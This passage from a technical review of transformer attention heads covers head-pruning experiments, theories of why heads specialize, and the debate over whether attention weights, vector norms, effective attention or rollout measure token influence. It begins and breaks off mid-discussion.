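Voita and colleagues began by ranking heads without removing any. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from image classification. It takes the score of the output token that the model ranks highest and divides it up backwards through the network, among the neurons that produced it. If neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of inputs $u$, then each input gets this share of $v$'s relevance:

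$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

An input that contributes 6 to a sum of 10 gets 60 percent of the relevance. A head's relevance is the sum of its neurons' relevance, divided by the total for its layer and averaged over all tokens the model generates on a test corpus. The method ignores activation functions, so its results are approximate, and it ranks heads only against others in the same layer.

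In each layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest. Voita and colleagues examined the attention maps of these heads and found positional and syntactic heads (by the 90 and 10 percent criteria given earlier), as well as rare-word heads, which point to the least frequent tokens in a sentence.

The positional heads were mostly the top-ranked ones. For the syntactic heads, Voita and colleagues tested four relations against the output of an automatic parser. The results resemble those for BERT. In the English–Russian model trained on news and similar text (the WMT data), the best head pointed from a verb to its direct object 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the best positional rule. From a noun to its adjective, the difference was much smaller, 74 percent against 72. Scores also depended on the training text. From verb to subject, the best head scored 45 percent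 in the WMT model and 77 percent in a model trained on film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). Voita and colleagues suspect this is because 91 percent of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, while subtitles often use "I" and "you", so a translator into Russian has to check the subject more often to choose the verb form.

Unexpectedly, every model had a rare-word head in its first layer, where it was by far the most relevant head. In the subtitle model, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66 percent of the sentences that contained a reasonably rare one.

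To find out whether the other heads matter, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$, a number that belongs to the head and doesn't depend on the sentence. A gate of 0 removes the head. Ideally, training would then include a penalty equal to the number of open gates, known as the $L_0$ norm:

$$L_0 = \sum_i \big(1 - [[g_i = 0]]\big)$$

The double brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. Training works by small adjustments, and this count doesn't respond to them. It is the same whether a gate is 0.9 or 0.1, and it falls only when the gate reaches exactly 0.

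The solution was to make the gates random during training. Each gate has its own distribution with parameters $\phi_i$. To sample from it, one draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly past both ends, and moves anything that now lies outside back to 0 or 1. The gate is therefore exactly 0 with some probability, and that probability changes smoothly with $\phi_i$. The relaxed penalty is the expected number of open gates, and Voita and colleagues add it to the ordinary translation loss:

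$$L_C(\phi) = \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\big), \qquad L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda L_C(\phi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's own parameters, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Every gate ended up almost always open or almost always closed, so one can delete the closed heads and use the rest as a normal transformer.

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and continued training the encoder together with its gates. They froze the decoder so that the functions of deleted encoder heads couldn't move there. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. Of the 48 encoder heads, 10 were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on WMT, and 4 were enough to stay within 0.25 on subtitles. With only 4 heads across six layers, at least two layers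 of the subtitle encoder had no attention left, only a feed-forward sublayer.

Voita and colleagues examined which roles survived as they pruned heads from the English–Russian subtitle model. With 17 heads left, every role they had identified was still present. When they pruned further, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads also began to track dependency relations. They concluded that specialized heads are the last to be pruned.

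They also put gates on all 144 heads, including those in decoder self-attention and decoder-to-encoder attention. On WMT, 58 heads were enough to stay within 0.24 BLEU of the full model. Encoder self-attention heads were pruned first and decoder-to-encoder heads last, which makes sense because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. The decoder self-attention heads that remained were mostly in the lower layers.

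A model trained with few heads from the start did worse than one pruned to the same number. Voita and colleagues took a WMT model pruned to 26 heads, reset all its parameters to random values and trained it again. The retrained model reached 28.41 BLEU, compared with 28.90 for the pruned one. The extra heads seem to help during training even if the finished model can do without them.

### Masking heads without retraining

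Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without further training. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, either 1 or 0, and set it to 0 to remove the head. They used a larger English-to-French translation model, with 16 heads in each attention sublayer, and a BERT-base they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another.

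They first removed each of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, one at a time. Only eight of these removals changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU, from a baseline of 36.05.

Removing all but the best head in a single attention sublayer did little harm in most cases. BERT's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, whichever layer was reduced to one head. The exception was the decoder-to-encoder attention in the last layer of the translation model, where leaving only one head lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third.

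To remove heads from the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues needed a quick way to rank them. They used the expected sensitivity of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ to the mask variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

The right-hand side multiplies the head's output $\text{Att}_h(x)$ by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A head scores low if it outputs little or if the loss hardly depends on its output. The absolute value stops texts on which the head helps from cancelling out texts on which it hurts. Since $I_h$ is a gradient, it describes the effect of turning the head down slightly, and deleting the head is a much bigger change. Even so, ranking heads by $I_h$ gave a better pruning order than ranking them by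 the measured effect of deleting each one alone.

Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent of heads at each step. They could remove 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of BERT's without noticeable harm, but quality fell sharply when they removed more.

### Why the limits differ

Voita and colleagues removed 79 percent of the encoder self-attention heads, while Michel and colleagues had to stop at 20 percent of the heads across all three types of attention. Part of the gap arises because encoder self-attention was the easiest type to prune in both studies.

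Retraining probably explains most of the remaining difference. When Michel and colleagues pruned only encoder self-attention, they could remove 80 percent of the heads and still get a BLEU of around 30, a loss of about 6 points. Voita and colleagues removed almost the same share and lost 0.15 points. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size, language pair and training data, but those differences alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

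| Study | Heads eligible for removal | Share removed | Retraining | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues, WMT | Encoder self-attention | 79% | Yes | 0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues, WMT | All three types | 60% | Yes | 0.24 BLEU |
| Michel and colleagues, translation | Encoder self-attention | 80% | No | About 6 BLEU |
| Michel and colleagues, translation | All three types | 20% | No | None noticeable |
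| Michel and colleagues, BERT | All heads | 40% | No | None noticeable |

Later work treats these as two different methods, which *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) calls pipelined pruning (removing heads after training) and joint pruning (removing them during training). Pruning without retraining shows how much the finished model depends on a head, while pruning with retraining shows how many heads a model needs if the remaining ones can take over the work.

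*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that studies that hold the other heads fixed mostly find no strong link between a head's importance and its interpretability, while studies that let the other heads adapt tend to end up with interpretable heads. It also notes that if the other heads change a lot during retraining, the survivors no longer correspond to heads in the original model. Voita and colleagues saw this happen when positional heads took on dependency relations. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a small translation encoder needs certain functions, but weaker evidence that the original heads with those functions were the important ones.

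### Redundant heads are not idle heads

Removing heads one at a time can make a useful head look useless, because another head may supply the same information. Suppose two heads both bring information about "John" into the vector for "he". Deleting either one has no effect, but deleting both loses the information.

Michel and colleagues' results show that the effects of removing heads one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together. The changes in BLEU from their 96 single-head deletions add up to a gain of about 2.6 points, so if heads contributed independently, removing all of the encoder's attention would improve the translations. But removing 80 percent of it lowers BLEU by about 6 points.

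Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, studied this in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They froze each model and gave every head a gate between 0 and 1, which they trained to make the model predict the right answers on a task. Then they trained the gates twice more, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. There are three possible outcomes:

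- If the gate stays open despite the push towards 0, the head helps with the task.
- If it stays closed despite the push towards 1, the head interferes.
- If it goes whichever way the push sends it, the head is irrelevant.

The number of heads a model can do without depends on the task. On syntax questions, 63 percent of heads were irrelevant and about 26 percent were helpful, while on mathematics problems 53 percent were helpful.

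Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds and got different sets of heads. For syntax in Llama 3.1 8B, only 1.4 percent of heads were helpful in all ten runs, but 68.5 percent were helpful in at least one. They conclude that the model contains several overlapping groups of heads, each of which is enough for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. If each task had one fixed set of heads, the runs should agree far more often than they did, although some of the variation may be noise in the fitting, and the 68.5 percent would probably rise with more runs.

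### Do the surviving heads track language?

Voita and colleagues suggested that the heads that survive pruning are the ones with a recognizable linguistic function. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested this in BERT-base in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* and found almost no connection between whether a head survived and whether it had such a function.

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on nine language-understanding tasks, with five random seeds for each. They then removed heads and whole feed-forward sublayers from least to most important, using the importance score from Michel and colleagues, for as long as the model kept at least 90 percent of its performance. They called the heads that survived under all five seeds for a task "super-survivors". They classified these heads' attention maps using the five types of Kovaleva and colleagues, of which only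 the heterogeneous type could reflect linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators. The correlation between being a super-survivor and having a heterogeneous map was 0.015, or 0.025 when they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, which better reflects how much each token contributes.

The heads that remained also differed from one seed to the next. Agreement between seeds ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the seed affected only the small task-specific layer on top of BERT. Prasanna and colleagues attribute this to the importance scores. Most heads score low at any given step, so it hardly matters which of them are removed.

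They then built "bad" subnetworks, mostly from heads and sublayers that had not survived, reset them to BERT's pretrained values and fine-tuned them again. These averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, about the same as older recurrent networks with good word vectors (0.66 and 0.68), so the discarded parts were clearly still useful. Random subnetworks of the same size mostly matched the good ones.

This result counts against the general idea that important heads are the linguistic ones, but it conflicts with Voita and colleagues' findings less than the correlation suggests, because the two studies categorize heads differently. Positional heads made up a large part of those that survived in the translation models, and Prasanna and colleagues class such heads as diagonal, not heterogeneous. They report that many of their important heads are diagonal too. The heterogeneous type, which they themselves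 call a crude upper bound, is a poor stand-in for "syntactic" because diagonal maps can also reflect grammar and heterogeneous maps need not. None of these studies measured whether BERT heads with high scores on dependency relations, such as head 8-10 for direct objects, survive more often than others.

The tasks also matter, because a translation model has to work out who did what to whom in nearly every sentence, while a model can often do well on BERT's test tasks by using shortcuts in the data. Prasanna and colleagues think these shortcuts are the likelier reason that even bad subnetworks do well. Specific linguistic functions seem to matter for translation encoders, at least in the models that Voita and colleagues tested, but this result doesn't seem to carry over to BERT on classification tasks.

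When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads from BERT, 22 percent of the heads remained at the end, compared with 49 percent when they also pruned feed-forward sublayers. BERT needed more of its heads when it had fewer feed-forward sublayers, an early hint that some of the apparent redundancy of heads comes from sublayers that most studies of heads ignored.

### Why heads specialize, and why some are spare

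The experiments don't explain why training produces both specialized and spare heads. Three recent theories address this question in models simple enough to analyze exactly.

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations between tokens a single attention layer can store. Take $m$ items, each of which must attend to exactly one other item. One might expect a single head to be enough, since no item ever needs to attend to two places. The difficulty is that the vectors have only $d$ dimensions, fewer than there are items, so they overlap. When a head looks for one target it also picks up traces of every other item it handles. In Adler's construction, a head of size $d_k$ that handles $B$ items has a signal proportional to $d_k$ and noise of about

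$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

For the signal to stay above the noise, $d_k$ must be at least of order $(B/d)^2 \log m$. A single head that handles all $m$ items needs a width of order $(m/d)^2 \log m$. If $m/d$ heads handle $d$ items each, every head needs a width of order only $\log m$, for a total of order $(m/d)\log m$. With eight times as many items as dimensions, one large head therefore needs about eight times the total width of eight small ones, apart from constant factors. Adler trained small attention layers on this task, and the smallest width that worked closely followed $(m/d)\log m$ ($R^2 = 0.94$).

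This gives a reason to build models with many small heads even if each token needs information from only one place. It also suggests why heads can be pruned, since a model with more total width than its relations require has spare heads, and several heads may store the same important relation because copies reduce noise. Adler shows that this explanation fits the pruning results but doesn't test it on a pruned language model. The argument about a single head also applies only to this type of construction, so a single head built differently might do better.

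*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) follows heads through training. In its task, each sequence contains one token with a hidden signal among tokens of pure noise, and the layer has to find that token. In one version, part of the signal is always the same and another part is positive in some sequences and negative in others. A head tuned to the positive version doesn't help with the negative one, so the layer needs at least two different heads to use that part. In the first phase of training, all heads quickly learn the constant part and stay nearly identical. In the second phase, which follows a plateau, the heads diverge, and if the signal has several varying parts, they learn them in order from strongest to weakest.

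Michel and colleagues had seen something similar in 2019, when they pruned a small German–English model after different amounts of training. In the first two passes through the data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, some heads were unimportant, and the model kept 85 to 90 percent of its score with up to 40 percent of its heads pruned.

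Sagitova and colleagues also find that surplus heads are harmful in their model. The model has no equivalent of an attention sink, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to adds noise. That might explain why removing a head sometimes raised BLEU. But real models often have sinks, and Sagitova and colleagues note that surplus heads are harmless in a related theoretical model.

The same laboratory then asked how much data specialization takes. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained a small BERT from scratch on datasets of different sizes. They measured how well its best head recovered dependency links, using the same attachment score as the earlier studies of trees. The score stayed low on small datasets, then rose steeply over a fairly narrow range of sizes, where the model's prediction error also changed abruptly. They derive this jump as a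 phase transition, or sharp threshold, in a simplified model that uses the same task as Sagitova and colleagues. The derivation relies on an assumption from statistical physics that they support with simulations but don't prove for this case. They say that experiments on a finite BERT can't establish a true phase transition.

They also found that if training doesn't penalize large parameters enough, there is an intermediate range of dataset sizes in which heads differ because they have fitted chance patterns in the training data, rather than because they have learned different parts of the signal. Two heads with clearly different attention maps may therefore not have different functions.

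### Pruning current generative models

Grouped-query attention, which most current models use, makes it harder to prune single heads. Saving memory requires removing a key-value head that several query heads share, so *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes key-value heads together with all of their query heads. Muse Glimmer 30B has only two key-value heads per layer, so the smallest such cut would remove half of a layer's heads.

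Removing heads from the upper layers tends to do the least harm. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) describes a method that removes heads only from those layers, then rescales the token vectors because removing heads changes their length. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two other models, this method worked better than earlier pruning methods that ignore depth, especially on text generation. The result matches the pattern Voita and colleagues found in the decoder of their translation model, which is the part most like a generative model.

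*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) links the spare heads to attention sinks. The researchers gave each head a sink score, which is its average attention weight on the special token that starts every text. They then deleted heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Deleting a head with a high sink score almost never changed the result, while deleting one with a low score sometimes did, most of all in Gemma, which has only 272 heads while the other two have more than 1,000 each.

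They then pruned the heads with the highest sink scores, without retraining or rescaling. The table gives the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
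| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8%, 64.1% | 10.2, 11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9%, 64.3% | 17.3, 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6%, 69.4% | 10.2, 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3%, 63.1% | 7.7, 20.6 |

This is better than the results from older criteria such as parameter size, which brought Llama's accuracy down to 40.3 percent when used for pruning. The result also fits the account of sinks as a way for a head to output almost nothing. BERT looks different. Prasanna and colleagues' super-survivors included a higher proportion of heads that attend to separators and punctuation than BERT has overall. Their category is broader than a single starting token, which may be part of the reason.

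In the Llama results, whether the removed heads seem redundant depends heavily on the test. Average accuracy fell by only 4 points, but perplexity nearly tripled. A rival method that considers both parameters and activations had lower accuracy (57.2 percent) but much better perplexity (10.8). Sok and colleagues had used MMLU to choose the heads, yet Llama's MMLU score dropped from 65.3 to 52.4 percent, so heads that were harmless to delete individually again did harm when deleted together.

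## Whether an attention weight measures influence

Studies of attention maps usually treat a large weight as a sign that one token strongly affected another. In 2019 researchers began to test this assumption, at first on models much simpler than BERT. The dispute that followed was partly about what counts as an explanation, and it led to better measures of what a head passes on.

### Shuffled, adversarial and erased weights

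In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers with a single attention layer. In most of them, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards) produces one vector per word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

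With an LSTM encoder, the attention weights agreed weakly with gradients, which here measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word's input. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With an encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely moved. They also searched for "adversarial" weights $\alpha'$, which differ as much as possible from the model's own weights $\alpha$ but give almost the same prediction $\hat{y}$. In simplified form, the search for each text was

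$$\max_{\alpha'} \ \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le 0.01$$

"Attention is not Explanation" reports a search for attention weights that differ as much as possible from a model's original weights while barely changing its prediction. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between the two sets of weights, up to a maximum of 0.69, and total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the predicted probabilities. The search often found weights close to the maximum JSD. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. When the model had predicted diabetes, moving the weight to other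 words did change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased some attention weights by setting them to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In a recurrent model that attends to whole sentences, erasing the largest sentence weight left the decision unchanged for more than 84 percent of documents on each of four datasets. They also erased weights one after another until the decision changed, in order of either weight or gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did. In models without an encoder, the weight order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

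Both studies therefore suggest that the encoder causes much of the problem. An LSTM's vector for "was" can contain information about "waste", so the classifier can get the same information from either word's vector. An attention weight then shows which vector the model used, but not which word the information came from.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 words and the model predicts only one number from it, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one valid explanation doesn't rule out others.

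They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, equal weights for all words did almost as well as learned ones (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942), so those datasets say little about attention. Then they trained a whole model as an adversary, with the loss

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

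Here $b$ is the original model, $a$ is the adversary, and KL is another measure of how much the weights differ. The adversary has to imitate the original model's predictions on all texts while attending to different words. It could do this, but its weights could not differ from the original's as much as in the text-by-text search without affecting the predictions.

Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If a set of weights picks out informative words, it should help this network too.

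| Weights given to the simple network | Film reviews (IMDb) | Film sentences (SST) | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original LSTM model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The LSTM's weights helped on all four tasks, and the adversary's were much worse on three. Trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though different weights can produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which matches the model's computation. Their adversaries show that one can't assume an attention map is the only faithful explanation.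 The adversaries may work only on certain tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference between sentences.

### What carries over to transformers

None of these three studies tested a transformer, and Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) included a fine-tuned BERT among its models and compared results across types of task. It argues that when a classifier reads a single text, its attention layer works like a gate that scales each word's vector, which would explain why shuffling the weights had so little effect. According to the survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the weights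 agreed with importance measures and human judgements on tasks with two texts, but not on tasks with one.

The 2019 tests also concerned a model's final prediction, and their attention layer came directly before it. A map from layer 5 of BERT is usually meant to show only what one head does with the vectors it receives, and shuffling results on an LSTM don't refute that claim. The encoder problem still applies, because the vectors that reach layer 5 already contain information from other tokens. A simpler problem is that the head's output depends on the vectors as well as the weights.

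### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write $f(x_j)$ for $v_j W_O$, the transformed vector that a head multiplies by its weight on token $j$. They measure a token's contribution by the length, or norm, of its term in the head's output:

$$\|a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\, \|f(x_j)\|$$

Suppose "he" gives a weight of 0.8 to [SEP] and 0.2 to "John". If the transformed vector is $(0.3, 0.4)$ for [SEP] and $(4, -3)$ for "John", the vectors have lengths 0.5 and 5. [SEP] contributes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and "John" contributes $0.2 \times 5 = 1.0$, which is two and a half times as much with a quarter of the weight.

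Differences this large occur in the BERT head where the lengths vary most, from 0.96 to 12.66. Across all heads, though, the standard deviation of the lengths averages only 22 percent of their mean, so the correction is small for most tokens.

For [SEP], the gap between attention weight and contribution is large. When Kobayashi and colleagues repeated Clark and colleagues' analysis on the same Wikipedia passages, they also found large weights on [SEP], but its contributions were small. The more weight a head gave to [SEP], the shorter the vector multiplied by that weight tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). These results directly support the no-op account of [SEP].

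Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of words like "the" in a way that attention maps don't show.

These results don't yet prove that length is a better measure than weight, so a test against human labels is useful. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its decoder-to-encoder attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to. In the best layer, picking the word with the largest weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8 percent, and picking the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0 percent. Two programs made for word alignment had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent.

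### Different weights, same output

Different attention weights can also give the same output, depending on the value vectors. For example, if a head has one-dimensional value vectors and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ and $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$ both give an output of 2. The first set of weights suggests that the head focuses on the middle token, while the second suggests that it mostly ignores that token.

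Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens whenever a text is sufficiently longer than the head size. Put the transformed vectors of all $n$ tokens in a matrix $T$ with one row per token. Its rank is at most the head size $d_h$, so there are at least $n - d_h$ independent directions $\tilde{a}$ for which $\tilde{a}T = 0$. Adding one of them to a row of weights leaves the output unchanged:

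$$(a + \tilde{a})\,T = aT$$

The new weights must also sum to 1, which removes at most one direction, and stay positive, which they do if the changes are small enough. BERT's heads have size 64, so with a 128-token text there are at least 63 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the head's output.

Brunner and colleagues propose to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. What remains, which they call effective attention, is

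$$a^{\perp} = a - \text{projection of } a \text{ onto } \{\tilde{a} : \tilde{a}T = 0\}$$

In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about $(0.14, 0.29, 0.43)$. These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they are no longer shares of a total. They also depend on the values, which is why the third token now ranks highest.

A head's attention weights aren't arbitrary even when other weights would give the same output. The head computes its weights from its queries and keys, and it may not be able to produce the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues ignored how the head computes the weights, and that the size of its key vectors strongly affects whether the weights are unique.

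Many head patterns look different under effective attention. Brunner and colleagues found that the peak in attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated part of Kovaleva and colleagues' classification of attention maps on five tasks. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the share of vertical maps fell from 31.8 to 13.0 percent, while the share of block maps, in which tokens attend to their own sentence, rose from 3.4 to 25.5 percent. The share of heterogeneous maps hardly changed on most tasks.

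This effect may be smaller than it appears. Inputs in MRPC's development set average 58 tokens, and in texts of up to 64 tokens effective attention normally equals ordinary attention. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128, so the filler tokens that pad shorter texts to that length may have contributed to the change. The two corrections give similar results for [SEP] but different results for [CLS]. Sun and Marasović found that [CLS] keeps its weight under effective attention, but its contribution is small when measured by vector length.

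### Tracing information back to the words

None of these measures looks beyond a single layer. If a head in layer 2 attends to the position of "John", it reads a vector that layer 1 has already changed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose attention rollout to follow the information back to the input. They average the weights over the heads of each layer into a matrix $A$, then give half of the total to the residual connection, which carries a token's own vector forward:

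$$\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the top layer to the bottom gives each input token's share of the final vectors. Suppose that in layer 1 "John" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.4 to itself, while "he" attends only to itself. After the layer, the vector for "John" counts as 70 percent "John" and 30 percent "Mary". If "he" then gives all its attention to "John" in layer 2, its new vector is 50 percent "he", 35 percent "John" and 15 percent "Mary", although the layer 2 attention map for "he" shows only "John".

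Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. They tested both methods on a 6-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with an unknown token and recording the change in the prediction. In the last layer, the correlation with importance was 0.29 for ordinary weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

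The benefit was much smaller on a pretrained model. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the last-layer correlations with gradients on a sentiment task were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and did not test them on a benchmark whose importance labels are independent of the model. Abnar and Zuidema note that the method needs an adjustment for generative models because the causal mask favours early tokens.

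Hidden token attribution, which Brunner and colleagues introduced, doesn't use the attention weights. It takes the gradient of an internal vector $e_j$ with respect to each input embedding $x_i$ and converts the sizes of these gradients into shares:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial e_j / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j / \partial x_k\|}$$

The gradient passes through the whole network below $e_j$, so it includes the effect of the feed-forward sublayers. In BERT, the median contribution of a token's own word to its vector was 30.6 percent after the first layer and 10.7 percent after the last. But the word was still the largest single contributor for 70 percent of tokens in the last layer, and a linear map could recover the original word in 93 percent of cases. So it's reasonable to say that head 8-10 links objects to their verbs, as long as "verb" means the vector at the verb's position,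 which also contains information from other words.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the method to individual heads, using only texts of up to 64 tokens to avoid the uniqueness problem. They computed two sets of shares for each head, one for the vectors that enter its layer and one for the original words. The shares for the incoming vectors closely matched the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.7 in all but two of the 144 heads. For the original words, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

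When attention is traced back to the words, vertical and diagonal maps look much like heterogeneous ones, in that the whole text contributes and nearby words contribute somewhat more. The block pattern remains visible up to about layer 4, which suggests that BERT first gathers context within each sentence and combines the sentences later. The attention maps show heads attending mostly to earlier text in the lower layers and mostly to later text in the upper ones, but the contributions of earlier and later words are much more even.

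Pascual and colleagues conclude that [SEP] stores general context, which other tokens then collect. Their measurements are still compatible with the no-op account, because they are shares that always sum to 1, even for a head that outputs almost nothing. The shares show where the information in the [SEP] vector comes from, and the vector lengths show that little of it reaches other tokens.

### The residual path and normalization

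Even a correct account of a head's output can exaggerate its effect, because the layer adds that output to a vector that may be much longer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their measure to include this addition and the layer normalization that follows it in BERT. Normalization divides the whole sum by one number and rescales each coordinate, so they could still split the result exactly into one vector per input token. They then computed the mixing ratio, which is the share of a token's new vector that comes from other tokens:

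$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{part from other tokens}\|}{\|\text{part from other tokens}\| + \|\text{part from token } i\|}$$

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with half the total for the residual path (as in rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
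| All of these and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's equal split therefore greatly overstates how much a layer mixes tokens. The ratio is higher for masked tokens (19 to 30 percent in the middle and upper layers), as one would expect from BERT's training task. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio helps explain why removing many heads does little damage. This is plausible, but a small addition can still be decisive if later layers respond to it strongly. Small additions also accumulate over twelve layers.

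The ratio is also hard to reconcile with hidden token attribution. By the ratio, a token keeps roughly 80 percent of its own vector in an average layer, but by hidden token attribution, its own word accounts for only 31 percent after the first layer. Part of the gap may come from how the two measures combine the other tokens. Suppose a token's own part has length 3, and 50 other tokens each add a vector of length 0.1 in unrelated directions. Adding their lengths gives 5, so the token's share is 37.5 percent. But adding the vectors first gives a length of only about 0.7, because they partly cancel, and the token's share is then 81 percent. A figure for the percentage of a vector that comes from context therefore means little without the method used to compute it.

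The 2021 measure still stops before the feed-forward sublayer, which Kobayashi and colleagues left for later work.

### Direction

Lengths also ignore where vectors point. If one token adds $(3, 0)$ to a head's output and another adds $(-2, 0)$, the output is $(1, 0)$. By length, the second token is a substantial contributor, although it works against the result. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore also considers the angle $\theta_j$ between a token's transformed vector and the output. Multiplying all three factors gives

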